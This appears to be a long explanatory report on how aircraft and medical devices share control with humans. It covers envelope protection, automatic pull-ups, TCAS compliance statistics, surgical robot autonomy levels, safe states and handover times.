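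The autopilot kept the aircraft flying for almost three hours and held it in a circuit near Athens until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. Greek fighter pilots who flew alongside saw two people in the cockpit besides the slumped pilots. FlightGlobal reported before the investigation ended that one of the two was allegedly a cabin attendant early in pilot training.

More machine authority would very probably have helped here. The aircraft had already detected the low cabin pressure, sounded a horn and released the passengers' oxygen masks. It only needed to link that measurement to the autopilot, as Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode does. Warnings were useless once the crew was unconscious, but a descent to breathable air might have revived them. The autopilot also kept the aircraft flying reliably for three hours, long enough for the pilots' incapacity to become fatal.

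### Germanwings 9525 and controls that pilots cannot switch off

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 waited until he was alone in the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He had rehearsed the settings on the previous flight. All 150 people on board died. Envelope protection could not prevent the crash, because the aircraft stayed inside its flight envelope until it hit the mountain.

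BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) shows that the aircraft's ground proximity warnings began 25 seconds before impact. A system like the F-16's Auto GCAS might have pulled the aircraft up, but a determined pilot could have cancelled it, so only a control that nobody in the cockpit could override would have stopped him.

In 2006, Boeing patented an autopilot, intended for hijackings, that nobody on board could disconnect once it was active. After the Germanwings crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency suggested that people on the ground should be able to take over an airliner. They would have had time to do so in that case, since a French defence controller tried to call the aircraft about two and a half minutes before it crashed.

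A control of this kind would have to keep working even if the pilot tried to disable it, so it would need its own power supply and authority over the engines and fuel. But crews have to be able to cut the power to equipment that is on fire. A link from the ground would also give attackers a way into the system without boarding the aircraft. And the system would have to distinguish a pilot trying to crash the aircraft from one attempting an emergency landing, since the US Airways captain was also using working controls to fly towards a place with no runway.

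False activations are the hardest problem because deliberate crashes by pilots are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner once in every 100 million flights and that the average flight lasts two hours. A perfect system would save one aircraft in 200 million flight hours. The fault on Qantas 72 caused a pitch-down once in 28 million hours, and an equally rare fault in the new system would occur about seven times in those 200 million hours. If two of the seven crews crashed because they could not switch the system off, it would destroy more aircraft than it saved.

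The cockpit door shows how such a device can go wrong. Airlines reinforced their doors to keep hijackers out, and the BEA found that the reinforcement made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the impact. Whoever was inside had final authority over entry, which is right in a hijacking but was fatal in this case. The investigators recommended stricter medical checks for pilots but, as Gulf Times' *Clearer rules on pilots mental health sought* reports, did not propose changing the locks.

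### What the same protection would do on other flights

A designer has to choose one rule for all flights. An accident report can establish that a protection was missing and would have prevented the crash, but not what it would have done on all the other flights.

| Accident | Rule that would probably have helped | Where the same rule could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Restore stall protection once two airspeeds agree | Flights on which the two airspeeds that agree are both wrong |
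| Colgan 3407 | A stall limit that the pilot cannot overpower | Lion Air 610, where a sensor falsely indicated a stall |
| Überlingen | Autopilots that must fly TCAS commands | Encounters in which the other aircraft transmits a false altitude |
| Helios 522 | Automatic descent at low cabin pressure | Flights over high mountains or close above other traffic |

The danger in the first row is real. The BEA examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in the cruise. On two of them, the autopilot came back on while two airspeeds agreed but were wrong. All 13 aircraft stayed inside the flight envelope, and 12 remained in alternate law until they landed. Keeping the stall protection on would have saved Air France 447, but there would have been no net benefit if the protection had acted on false airspeeds and crashed even one of the other 13 aircraft.

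The BEA chose those 13 flights because it had crew reports and recorded data for them, and it left out several others for lack of information, so they are not a random sample either. It separately discusses a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, on which both pilots pulled up after the probes iced over, one of them as far as the stick would go. They came close to the same mistake, but they pushed down hard when the stall warning sounded and recovered without protection. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

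Two other reports cover flights that a protection may have saved. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that became so slow on approach to Paris in July 2012 that its angle-of-attack protection activated. BEA's *Passage sous la vitesse d'évolution en finale, remise de gaz* (2013) describes the same protection activating three months earlier on an Air France A320 approaching Tel Aviv. Neither aircraft was damaged, but nobody can say whether the crews would have noticed their low speed in time without the protection.

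Hindsight also distorts judgements of the crews. A stall warning that sounds for 54 seconds seems impossible to miss once one knows that the aircraft was stalling. But the warning had also sounded on nine of the 13 similar flights, and many crews on such flights thought it inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing. On Ethiopian 302, the stick shaker gave a false stall warning. An investigator knows afterwards whether a warning was true, but the pilot did not know at the time, and the designer had to decide years earlier whether the machine should act on it.

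## Fleet statistics and pilot reports

Fleet statistics divide the number of accidents by the number of flights, including the uneventful ones that accident reports leave out. They can therefore show whether aircraft with envelope protection crash less often, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

### Loss of control by aircraft generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. Generation 3, from 1980, has electronic displays and flight management computers. Generation 4, which began with the A320 in 1988, adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection.

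| | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in 2025 | 14.3 million | About 21 million |
| Fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, 2016–2025 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal accidents of all kinds per million flights, 2016–2025 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hull losses (aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing) per million flights, 2016–2025 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Generation 4 has a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents, averaged over each generation's whole service life. It had flown 293 million flights by the end of 2025.

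Airbus gives no accident counts by generation, but its traffic figures imply that 0.06 per million means only about eight accidents in ten years. At the same rate, generation 4 would have had nine or ten. The chance of it having none would then be less than one in a thousand, so luck does not explain the gap. However, the ten-year window makes generation 4 look safer because it leaves out Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501, which lost their protection, stalled and crashed before 2016.

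The category also excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure. If an envelope protection acted on false data and crashed an aircraft, statisticians would probably count the crash as a system failure. The loss-of-control rate therefore reflects the accidents that envelope protection prevents but can leave out the crashes it causes.

Classification can be inconsistent too. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) uses categories assigned by an industry team. It lists only one fatal accident for eastern and southern Africa since 2016, a system failure with 157 deaths, which must be Ethiopian 302. It lists no fatal system failures for airlines in Asia and the Pacific, so Lion Air 610 must be in another category, although MCAS acted on a false sensor reading in both crashes.

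Even the zero for generation 4 depends on such choices. Boeing lists two fatal losses of control and one fire for Middle Eastern airlines, with 128 deaths on board and one on the ground. EgyptAir 804 and flydubai 981 account for all 128 deaths on board. The remaining accident is almost certainly the 2016 crash of an Emirates 777 during a go-around at Dubai, after which a firefighter died. The 777 belongs to generation 4, so counting the crash would give that generation a rate of about 0.006 per million, still roughly a tenth of generation 3's.

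The rate for all fatal accidents avoids most of these problems because it includes crashes that the automation caused. Generation 4's rate is less than a third of generation 3's. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise generation 4's rate from 0.04 to about 0.05.

### How much of the difference is due to envelope protection

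Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Safety depends on the airline too. According to Boeing, North American airlines lost 0.19 aircraft per million departures between 2016 and 2025, while those in western and central Africa lost 11.63, about 60 times the rate. If older aircraft tend to end up with riskier airlines, generation 3 will look worse even if its design is just as safe.

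Comparing similar aircraft reduces this problem. The Boeing 737 has kept conventional controls through several versions and competes with the A320 on the same kinds of routes.

| Aircraft | Limits on the pilot | Hull losses (fatal ones) | Hull losses per million departures (fatal ones) | Approximate departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | No fly-by-wire limits | 68 (21) | 0.88 (0.27) | 77 million |
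| 737-600 to -900 | No fly-by-wire limits | 23 (11) | 0.16 (0.08) | 144 million |
| A320 family before the neo | Hard limits | 32 (14) | 0.17 (0.07) | 188 million |

Between the two versions of the 737, the rate of hull losses fell by 82% and the rate of fatal hull losses by 70%, without Airbus-style envelope protection. Some of this fall reflects age, since an airline is more likely to write off an old aircraft than to repair it, and the newer 737s are not yet old. But it shows that a large improvement between generations need not come from limiting what the pilot can do.

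The newer 737 and the A320 have almost the same record. Envelope protection could still be useful, because loss of control accounted for only six of the 31 fatal accidents since 2016 in Boeing's count. Preventing all six would cut the total by about a fifth, a difference too small to detect between 14 fatal hull losses and 11.

Fatal runway excursions provide another check, because envelope protection should do little to prevent them, yet generation 4's rate is 60% lower than generation 3's. Suppose that other improvements between the generations would have cut loss of control by the same 60%. Without envelope protection, generation 4's loss-of-control rate would then be 40% of generation 3's. It is actually 9%, which is more than three-quarters lower. This crude estimate suggests that envelope protection has prevented many accidents, though fewer than the 91% figure implies.

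The statistics are weaker evidence on whether the limits should be hard. Generation 4's low rate also covers Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Boeing counts four hull losses of the 777 and six of the A330, with two fatal losses of each type. These numbers are too small to show which design is safer, especially since the best-known A330 loss, Air France 447, happened after the aircraft had lost its hard limits.

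Causes are also hard to separate in the safety records of fighters. A former Air Force test pilot who now works with Airbus told the Flight Test Safety Committee that loss of control had caused an F-4 accident about every two months. The F-16, whose computers limit the pilot, has had an excellent record, but its designers also made more than 200 wind-tunnel entries to get its shape right. The speaker gave just as much praise to the T-38, a trainer without fly-by-wire that "will not depart controlled flight".

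Pilots' unions still regard loss of control as a pressing problem. *IFALPA's Renewed Push Against Loss of Control Accidents* (de Vos, 2026) reports that it overtook controlled flight into terrain as the main contributor to deaths between 2019 and 2024. This is compatible with Airbus' figures, because the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 72% over 20 years, while the rate for flight into terrain fell by 94%. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants clearer information about trim and angle of attack, and more hand-flying practice in degraded control laws.

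Figures from a single year add little to the comparison between aircraft generations. The airline association IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, so there was no difference to measure that year.

### Aircraft saved by automatic pull-ups

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) for fighter jets had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). One of the aircraft had two people on board.

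The count of aircraft saved is probably out of date. Asia Times reported nine, with the last confirmed case in January 2020. *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (The Aviationist, 2022) gave 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The F-16 figure works out to about 1.6 a year from late 2014, and at that pace the system would have saved about seven more by the end of 2026. A lack of updates is therefore a more likely explanation for the old total than an end to the saves.

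To call something a save, reviewers have to judge what would have happened without the system. The Air Force Safety Center's reviews can take up to three months. Even then, experts can disagree, as Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* found for the F-22:

- In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska banked to 135 degrees and dived at about 600 mph. The system pulled the aircraft out about 2,600 feet above the ground. Everyone counts this as a save.
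- In March 2021, a pilot looking for another aircraft dived towards the Pacific at about 800 mph. The system took over, and the F-22 came within 1,730 feet of the water. The Safety Center counts it, but Lockheed Martin does not.
- In December 2016, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered by hand at 1,430 feet. The Safety Center counts this too, because the pilot had not realised that the aircraft was descending.

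Lockheed Martin follows a separate Defense Department review that accepted only the Alaska case. The F-22 also has a simpler version of the system, which protects a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain. Dropping below that altitude does not prove that the aircraft was about to hit anything, and Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis.

In the 2016 case a warning succeeded, so the case is weak evidence for machine-initiated takeover. The count of F-16 saves is more convincing because that system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. But calculating the system's reliability would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. That figure describes the system's capability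 rather than a success rate measured in service.

Nuisance activations are even harder to count. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* records more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a test programme, after which engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers, partly to reduce false pull-ups. The Air Force does not appear to have published a rate for ordinary flying. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* draws on a survey of 142 F-16 pilots shortly after the system entered service, but a survey of acceptance cannot replace a log of false activations. Installations are also planned on Israeli F-16s and, according to Aviation Week, on two types of US Navy jet. The operators of those fleets could supply the missing rates by publishing flying hours and false activations along with saves.

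### How often pilots obey TCAS

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, usually leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, so it is a good test of a system that only advises. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, used radar to check how pilots responded to its advice over a year of flights in the core of Europe, about nine million flight hours (Drozdowski, 2020, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment*).

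Pilots followed only 38% of TCAS commands correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases, according to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the federations of controllers and pilots. FlightGlobal reports that pilots never followed more than 30% of commands to climb or descend correctly, manoeuvred in the opposite direction in up to 22% of cases, and responded too slowly to reach the required vertical speed in about half. Airbus cites a Eurocontrol study in which more than 40% of commands were not followed correctly. The summaries may cover different kinds of command or different editions of the study, but in all of them pilots failed to follow a large share of commands correctly.

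Eurocontrol's magazine, HindSight, mentions surveillance delays, which could make a prompt response look late in radar data. Measured compliance also depends on the definition used. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of a command's duration.

TCAS still seems to work fairly well. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about five. If only correct responses helped, and each of the two crews had an independent 38% chance of responding correctly, the risk would fall by a factor of only 2.6. Either many imperfect responses still prevent collisions, or the estimate of five is based on better compliance than the radar study found. Eurocontrol accepts that its study cannot directly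 show how much safety is lost.

The earlier example comparing warnings with automatic action assumed that people heed 80% of warnings, which seems high for TCAS. The autopilot can fly the command instead of relying on the pilot. Pritchett and Fleming found that this increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

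Training is a cheaper remedy, and it worked in the same experiment, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. There is room for more training. Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots' training covered crossing commands only about 30% of the time, and that about 5% of pilots involved in a disregarded command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training doesn't help when TCAS gives no commands, and Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found aircraft flying in the region every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic alerts.

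Obeying an automated command can also cause injuries. Two of the 36 accidents in Boeing's list for 2025 involved serious injuries on aircraft that responded to a TCAS command during cruise. The list does not show whether a pilot or an autopilot was flying, or whether a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough.

### Successes that nobody records

In 2013, a working group from the FAA and the aviation industry published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a study of how crews use cockpit automation. It drew on accident and incident reports, confidential pilot reports, interviews with manufacturers and airlines, and notes by trained observers who sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The group concluded that pilots frequently deal with operational risks, including equipment malfunctions, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes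 rely too much on automation and get confused about its modes.

The observers could see crews fix problems that nobody would have reported. Confidential reports cannot give a success rate, because pilots choose which events to write up and many corrections are too routine to mention. Observation has its own bias, since a crew may take more care when someone is watching.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crews correct 99 of every 100 false activations and that envelope protection prevents 99 of every 100 stalls pilots would otherwise cause. Accident files would contain one failure of each kind and none of the 198 successes. Someone who read only those files would conclude that neither pilots nor computers could be trusted.

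Airlines already have some of the missing data, because they routinely analyse flight recordings. The *TCAS RA Survey* recommends using these recordings to monitor how crews respond to TCAS, and airlines could also use them to count activations of envelope protection. Not every activation would be a save, because an Airbus limit acts before the aircraft stalls, when many pilots would have lowered the nose themselves. To estimate the number of saves, researchers would have to compare these flights with similar ones on aircraft without the protection and count how often those crews recovered in time.

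## How surgical and clinical devices divide control with clinicians

Designers of medical devices have to plan for handovers to clinicians that are slower than those in a cockpit, and for some that cannot happen in time. A pilot taking over from an autopilot is already at the controls, but a surgeon taking over from a robot may be across the room without sterile gloves, with the robot's arms blocking the way to the patient. When an implanted defibrillator acts, there may be no clinician within miles.

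### Six levels of autonomy

Levels of autonomy rank devices by how much they decide and do by themselves. The best-known scale for surgery comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial that adapted the idea from self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A remotely controlled robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
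| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or helps while the human keeps continuous control | A robot that keeps a tool inside a virtual boundary |
| 2: Task autonomy | Performs a task that the human starts | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies, from which the human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move |
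| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a human | A robotic surgeon, which in 2017 was science fiction |

The example for level 3 fits its definition badly, because the wearer of the leg does not approve each adjustment. For emergencies, the important difference is between level 1 and level 2. The work stops if the surgeon lets go of a level 1 robot, whereas a level 2 robot continues until it finishes or someone intervenes.

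In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a review in npj Digital Medicine, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a similar scale to robots that the US regulator had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots, of which 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots were the TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements; a robot that plans and guides prostate biopsies; and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records, including all three at level 3.

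Raters disagree about which level some devices belong to. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, at level 1, although it copies the surgeon's movements and so fits Yang's level 0. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, and *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) states that robot-assisted surgery as a whole has reached level 4. Lee's rating of bone milling seems closer to Yang's definitions, because the surgeon approves the plan before the robot cuts, so the robot makes no medical decisions. Laser eye surgery might belong at level 2, since the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser carries them out.

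*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission describes autonomy by who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result, rather than by a single number. The main designs divide these four tasks roughly as follows.

| Design | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
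|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, copying the surgeon's hands | Surgeon |
| Bone saw with a haptic boundary | Surgeon and software | Surgeon | Surgeon, within the robot's limits | Surgeon and robot |
| Robot with an approved plan | Software | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon and robot |
| Learned policy | Policy | Policy | Robot | Surgeon |
| Implanted defibrillator | Device, within a doctor's settings | Device | Device | Device |

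By this measure, the defibrillator, a technology from the 1980s, acts more independently than any robot in Lee's review.

### A robot that moves only with the surgeon

The surgeon operates a da Vinci from a console, looking into a viewer and moving two handles, while an assistant stands beside the patient. Intuitive Surgical (2014), the manufacturer, describes the sequence in a manual for an older model, the da Vinci Si:

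1. The surgeon leans into the viewer, where infrared sensors detect the head. Without that signal, the arms will not move.
2. The surgeon "matches grips" by moving the handles slightly and then setting them to the same angle as the instrument's jaws. This keeps the robot from dropping tissue that it was already holding.
3. The instruments follow the surgeon's hands, with movements scaled down by as much as three to one.
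4. When the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, the instruments stop following.

Intuitive's current console still locks the robot's arms in place if the surgeon pulls out of the display, according to the company's article *Problem Solver*. The surgeon has to lean back before letting go of the handles, because loose handles could move by themselves and move the instruments too.

The sensors detect only whether a head is in the viewer, so a surgeon who fainted there might still count as present. The assistant at the bedside can then intervene by moving any arm by hand, which makes all the instruments stop following the console. Anyone can also press an emergency stop button on the console or cut the power at the back of the cart that carries the arms.

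### A bone saw with a haptic boundary

A haptic boundary is a limit that a robot enforces by physically resisting the surgeon's hand. The best-known example is Stryker's Mako, a robotic arm for knee and hip replacements. Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, explain the steps:

1. The surgeon uses a scan to choose the size and position of the implant. This determines which bone to remove and where the boundary lies.
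2. During the operation, the surgeon identifies landmarks on the exposed bone so that the computer can match the scan to the patient, a step called registration.
3. The surgeon guides the saw by hand and can move it freely inside the boundary.
4. If the saw reaches the boundary, the arm's motors push back.

The Mako also beeps, vibrates and changes the colours on its screen, according to *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*. Stryker's *Mako Total Knee* says the system has an automatic switch-off to keep the blade from cutting outside the planned area.

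Smith & Nephew's handheld Navio uses what surgeons call boundary control. The surgeon can move the tool anywhere, but the device slows or blocks the cutting tip at the edge of the area the plan allows to be cut. This suits a small device because resisting the surgeon's hand takes strong motors. Souipas and colleagues cite forces of 176 to 198 newtons for drilling into a human thigh bone, about the weight of an 18 to 20 kilogram load.

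A haptic boundary can be a hard limit, or designers can tune its resistance so that a surgeon can deliberately push through it. Even a hard limit gives way a little. In one test of a small prototype, the tool went an average of 2.7 millimetres past the edge of its safe region and stayed outside for about three-quarters of a second. An overshoot of that size could matter next to an artery, though it might not in the middle of a bone.

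The boundary is also accurate only if the registration is. If someone knocks a tracking marker after the computer has matched the scan to the bone, the robot will enforce the wrong boundary, and the screen will show a perfect cut because it relies on the same marker. This is a common-cause failure, like the frozen probes that gave matching readings on the Lufthansa A321. The surgeon needs a check that does not depend on the tracker. In *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach*, a description of a Mako technique, the surgeon checks each cut with callipers before making the next. This check cannot undo a bad cut, but it can keep the surgeon from making four more with the same false registration.

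If the surgeon disagrees with the boundary, the robot still enforces it for as long as the surgeon keeps using the robot. The surgeon can stop, change the plan or finish with ordinary instruments, and there is usually time to do so even when the bone is half cut.

### A robot that carries out an approved plan

The TSolution One robot cuts the bone itself. Its software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon adjusts and approves. The surgeon then fixes the leg in place and registers the bone. The robot mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor, ready to press a stop button. If the bone shifts, the cutter has to stop until the surgeon registers the bone again, because the plan no longer matches its position.

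The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon marks the tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot moves the jet over the marked area. The jet runs only while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal. A pedal of this kind is safer than a stop button if the surgeon collapses or looks away, because stopping doesn't require an action.

In some radiosurgery, a robotic arm aims a beam of radiation at a tumour that moves as the patient breathes. Cameras follow markers on the chest, and a computer uses occasional X-rays to match the markers' positions to the tumour's. The arm then moves with the tumour. Clinicians approve the dose and target beforehand and can interrupt the beam, but they could not steer it by hand through a breath, which lasts about four seconds.

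In all three cases, the surgeon has time to think before making the main decision. During treatment, the supervisor has the narrower job of checking the robot's movements against the plan.

### A learned policy that chooses its next action

A learned policy is a neural network, trained on recordings of people operating, that turns camera images into movements. It has no complete plan for the surgeon to approve. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits:

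1. The surgeon placed the instruments and checked that their position lay within the range covered by the training recordings.
2. The surgeon handed control to the policy and told it by keypress which phase of the operation it was in.
3. The policy issued new movements five times a second and decided when to fire the electric cutting tool.
4. The surgeon watched from the console and could take control back at any moment.

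Separate software would stop the arm if its joints neared their limits, or if an instrument moved more than 5 millimetres from its pivot point in the body wall. This is run-time assurance, as in the F-16's automatic pull-up. In one rabbit, the joint monitor stopped the arm at the handover, before the policy had moved anything.

Other policies also choose the phase. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes one of them, SRT-H, as a hierarchy of policies that plans an operation step by step. An upper network processes the images and outputs an instruction in words, such as to grasp the gallbladder or correct the last movement, and a lower network carries it out. A surgeon can therefore read what the robot is about to do and replace the instruction. This gives the supervisor a little of what a plan would provide, although the words do not specify exactly where the blade will go.

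*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that trains several copies of a robot's control policy and calls a human when the copies disagree or the robot seems likely to fail.

The designer sets the thresholds to fit the time allotted for supervision, so if that time is short, the robot may not alert anyone during a dangerous operation. The method also estimates the risk of failing at the task, and *Physical AI* points out that this differs from the risk of hurting someone.

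### Devices that treat without asking

A closed-loop device monitors the patient and adjusts treatment without a command for each change. The patient or doctor agrees to this in advance, much as Inagaki proposed for life-saving automation.

An implanted defibrillator times the heartbeat and, if enough beats come too fast, may first try to restore the rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing. If that fails, or if the heart is already quivering instead of pumping, the device charges, usually checks the rhythm again and delivers a shock. The patient cannot veto the shock. This is reasonable when the heart has stopped pumping, because the patient loses consciousness in about ten seconds, but it also applies to a conscious patient whose device misreads a harmless rhythm. A clinician can reprogram the device or hold a magnet over it. On most models, the magnet suspends shocks while it stays in place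 and leaves ordinary pacing on.

Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. An algorithm adjusts the dose every few minutes. On most systems, the user and the doctor set the background rates, and the user can order an extra dose, pause delivery or return to manual control.

Beta Bionics' iLet leaves the user much less control. The user enters a body weight to start it and later tells it only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. Neither the user nor the doctor can set the background rate. The user cannot order a correction dose but can choose a somewhat higher or lower glucose target. The main other override is to disconnect the pump and inject insulin by other means. The design spares users from doing diabetes calculations and making mistakes in them, but a user who knows that a long run is coming has few ways to adjust for it.

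In closed-loop anaesthesia, a computer adjusts the flow of a drug such as propofol to keep a measure of brain activity near a target. The anaesthetist sets the target and can change it, give a dose by hand or switch to manual control at any time. The measure can be wrong. For example, muscle activity in the forehead can make a patient seem more awake than they are, and the computer may respond by giving more of the drug. An anaesthetist who also watches blood pressure and the progress of the operation has a good chance of noticing the error.

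### When stopping does harm

A system's safe state is the condition it falls back to when it stops or hands over control. Standing still is usually safe for a factory robot, but Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* that a surgical robot that powers down mid-operation can injure or kill the patient.

If a robot locks its arm while a needle is in the liver, the tissue can tear, because the liver moves by a centimetre or more with each breath while the needle stays fixed. The robot should instead let the needle move with the liver or withdraw it along its entry path. For a related reason, Intuitive Surgical warns staff not to move the operating table while its da Vinci robot is attached to the patient.

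When a blood vessel is open, the right response depends on what the robot is holding. After an emergency stop, the da Vinci's instruments stay in place and closed jaws remain closed, though Intuitive Surgical cautions that their grip may weaken. Freezing is the best response if the jaws are clamping the vessel, but it lets the patient bleed if they are elsewhere. Some faults require a restart, and staff are supposed to remove every instrument for it, including one that may be holding a vessel shut.

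For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 people who work in robotic surgery how to detach a robot in a crisis. In the last round, all 40 who voted agreed that the arm controlling the bleeding should stay until the team has another way to control it. A smaller majority, 34 of 41, agreed that the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the team decides to detach the robot, even if the patient is still bleeding. This was the lowest share for any statement that passed. The results are opinions rather than outcomes, but two-thirds of the panel had been through at least one such emergency.

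The da Vinci lets bedside staff take control from the surgeon at any time, but nearly all of the panel thought that staff should not start removing instruments without the surgeon's explicit instruction, even in the most urgent cases. The person at the bedside may not be able to tell which arm is holding the vessel.

Stopping a drug has delayed effects. If a propofol infusion halts, the patient may wake within minutes, possibly while still paralysed by another drug. Some drugs that support blood pressure wear off even faster. When an insulin pump stops, the insulin already under the skin keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours, but after a longer interruption the patient can become dangerously short of insulin.

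### Handover time and time to harm

A safe state has to last until a human is ready. According to *Physical AI*, a robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) calculates that the supervisor of a robot cutting tumours out of model kidneys has about three seconds to respond, because the tool moves at 2 millimetres per second and has a 6-millimetre margin. The arm begins a controlled stop within 0.008 seconds of the supervisor stopping the program, so nearly all the delay comes from the supervisor's reaction time. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds, the tool travels 3 millimetres, but at 6 millimetres per second the same response would be too late. Cutting slowly therefore improves safety more than a faster stop button could. An assistant can also unplug the cutting tool,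 which removes its power at once, or block outside commands to the arms, which then hold the tools still.

Reaching the patient takes much longer than stopping the robot. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026), six experienced hospital teams responded to a simulated cardiac arrest on a mannequin. Detaching the robot took an average of 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with a Hugo, a rival system. The average time from the arrest to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third, well within the recommended two minutes. In an earlier study by the same group, routine detachment from real patients, with no need to hurry, took four to six minutes.

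Serious bleeding can leave less time, because the surgeon may have to put on gloves and open the abdomen after the robot is out of the way. An adult has about five litres of blood, so a patient losing, for example, half a litre a minute would lose 40% of it in four minutes. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites a training programme of 20 simulations that cut the time needed to switch to open surgery by 55%.

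The following times are rough and assume that things go badly.

| Design | Safe state | Time for a human to take over | Time until serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | Arms lock and jaws stay closed | 20 to 40 seconds to detach it, longer to open the abdomen | Minutes in a cardiac arrest or major bleed |
| Bone saw with a haptic boundary | Saw stops | About a second | Under a second near an artery, but long once the saw has stopped |
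| Robot with an approved plan | Cutter, jet or beam stops | About a second to stop it, minutes to resume | Seconds if it keeps cutting in the wrong place |
| Learned policy | Cutting power off, arms still, surgeon in control | A second or more | About three seconds in the kidney example |
| Implanted defibrillator | Shocks off, pacing on | Minutes for an ambulance | Minutes |
| Automated insulin delivery | A preset background rate, or doses based on finger-prick readings, with an alarm | Minutes if the user is awake, hours if asleep | Usually hours |
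| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Last suitable drug rate, with an alarm | Seconds | Minutes |

The defibrillator's safe state protects the patient from needless shocks but withholds treatment in the emergency the device is meant for. That safe state is therefore suitable only when someone with another defibrillator is close by. Closed-loop anaesthesia has a wider safety margin if the anaesthetist stays in the room and keeps watching.

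### Constant control or faster action

The best practical argument for constant surgeon control is that it removes part of the handover. A surgeon who is already moving the instruments knows where they are and what the tissue feels or looks like, and doesn't have to notice a robot's error before correcting it. Anatomy also varies, and an operation can reveal something that no scan or training recording contained.

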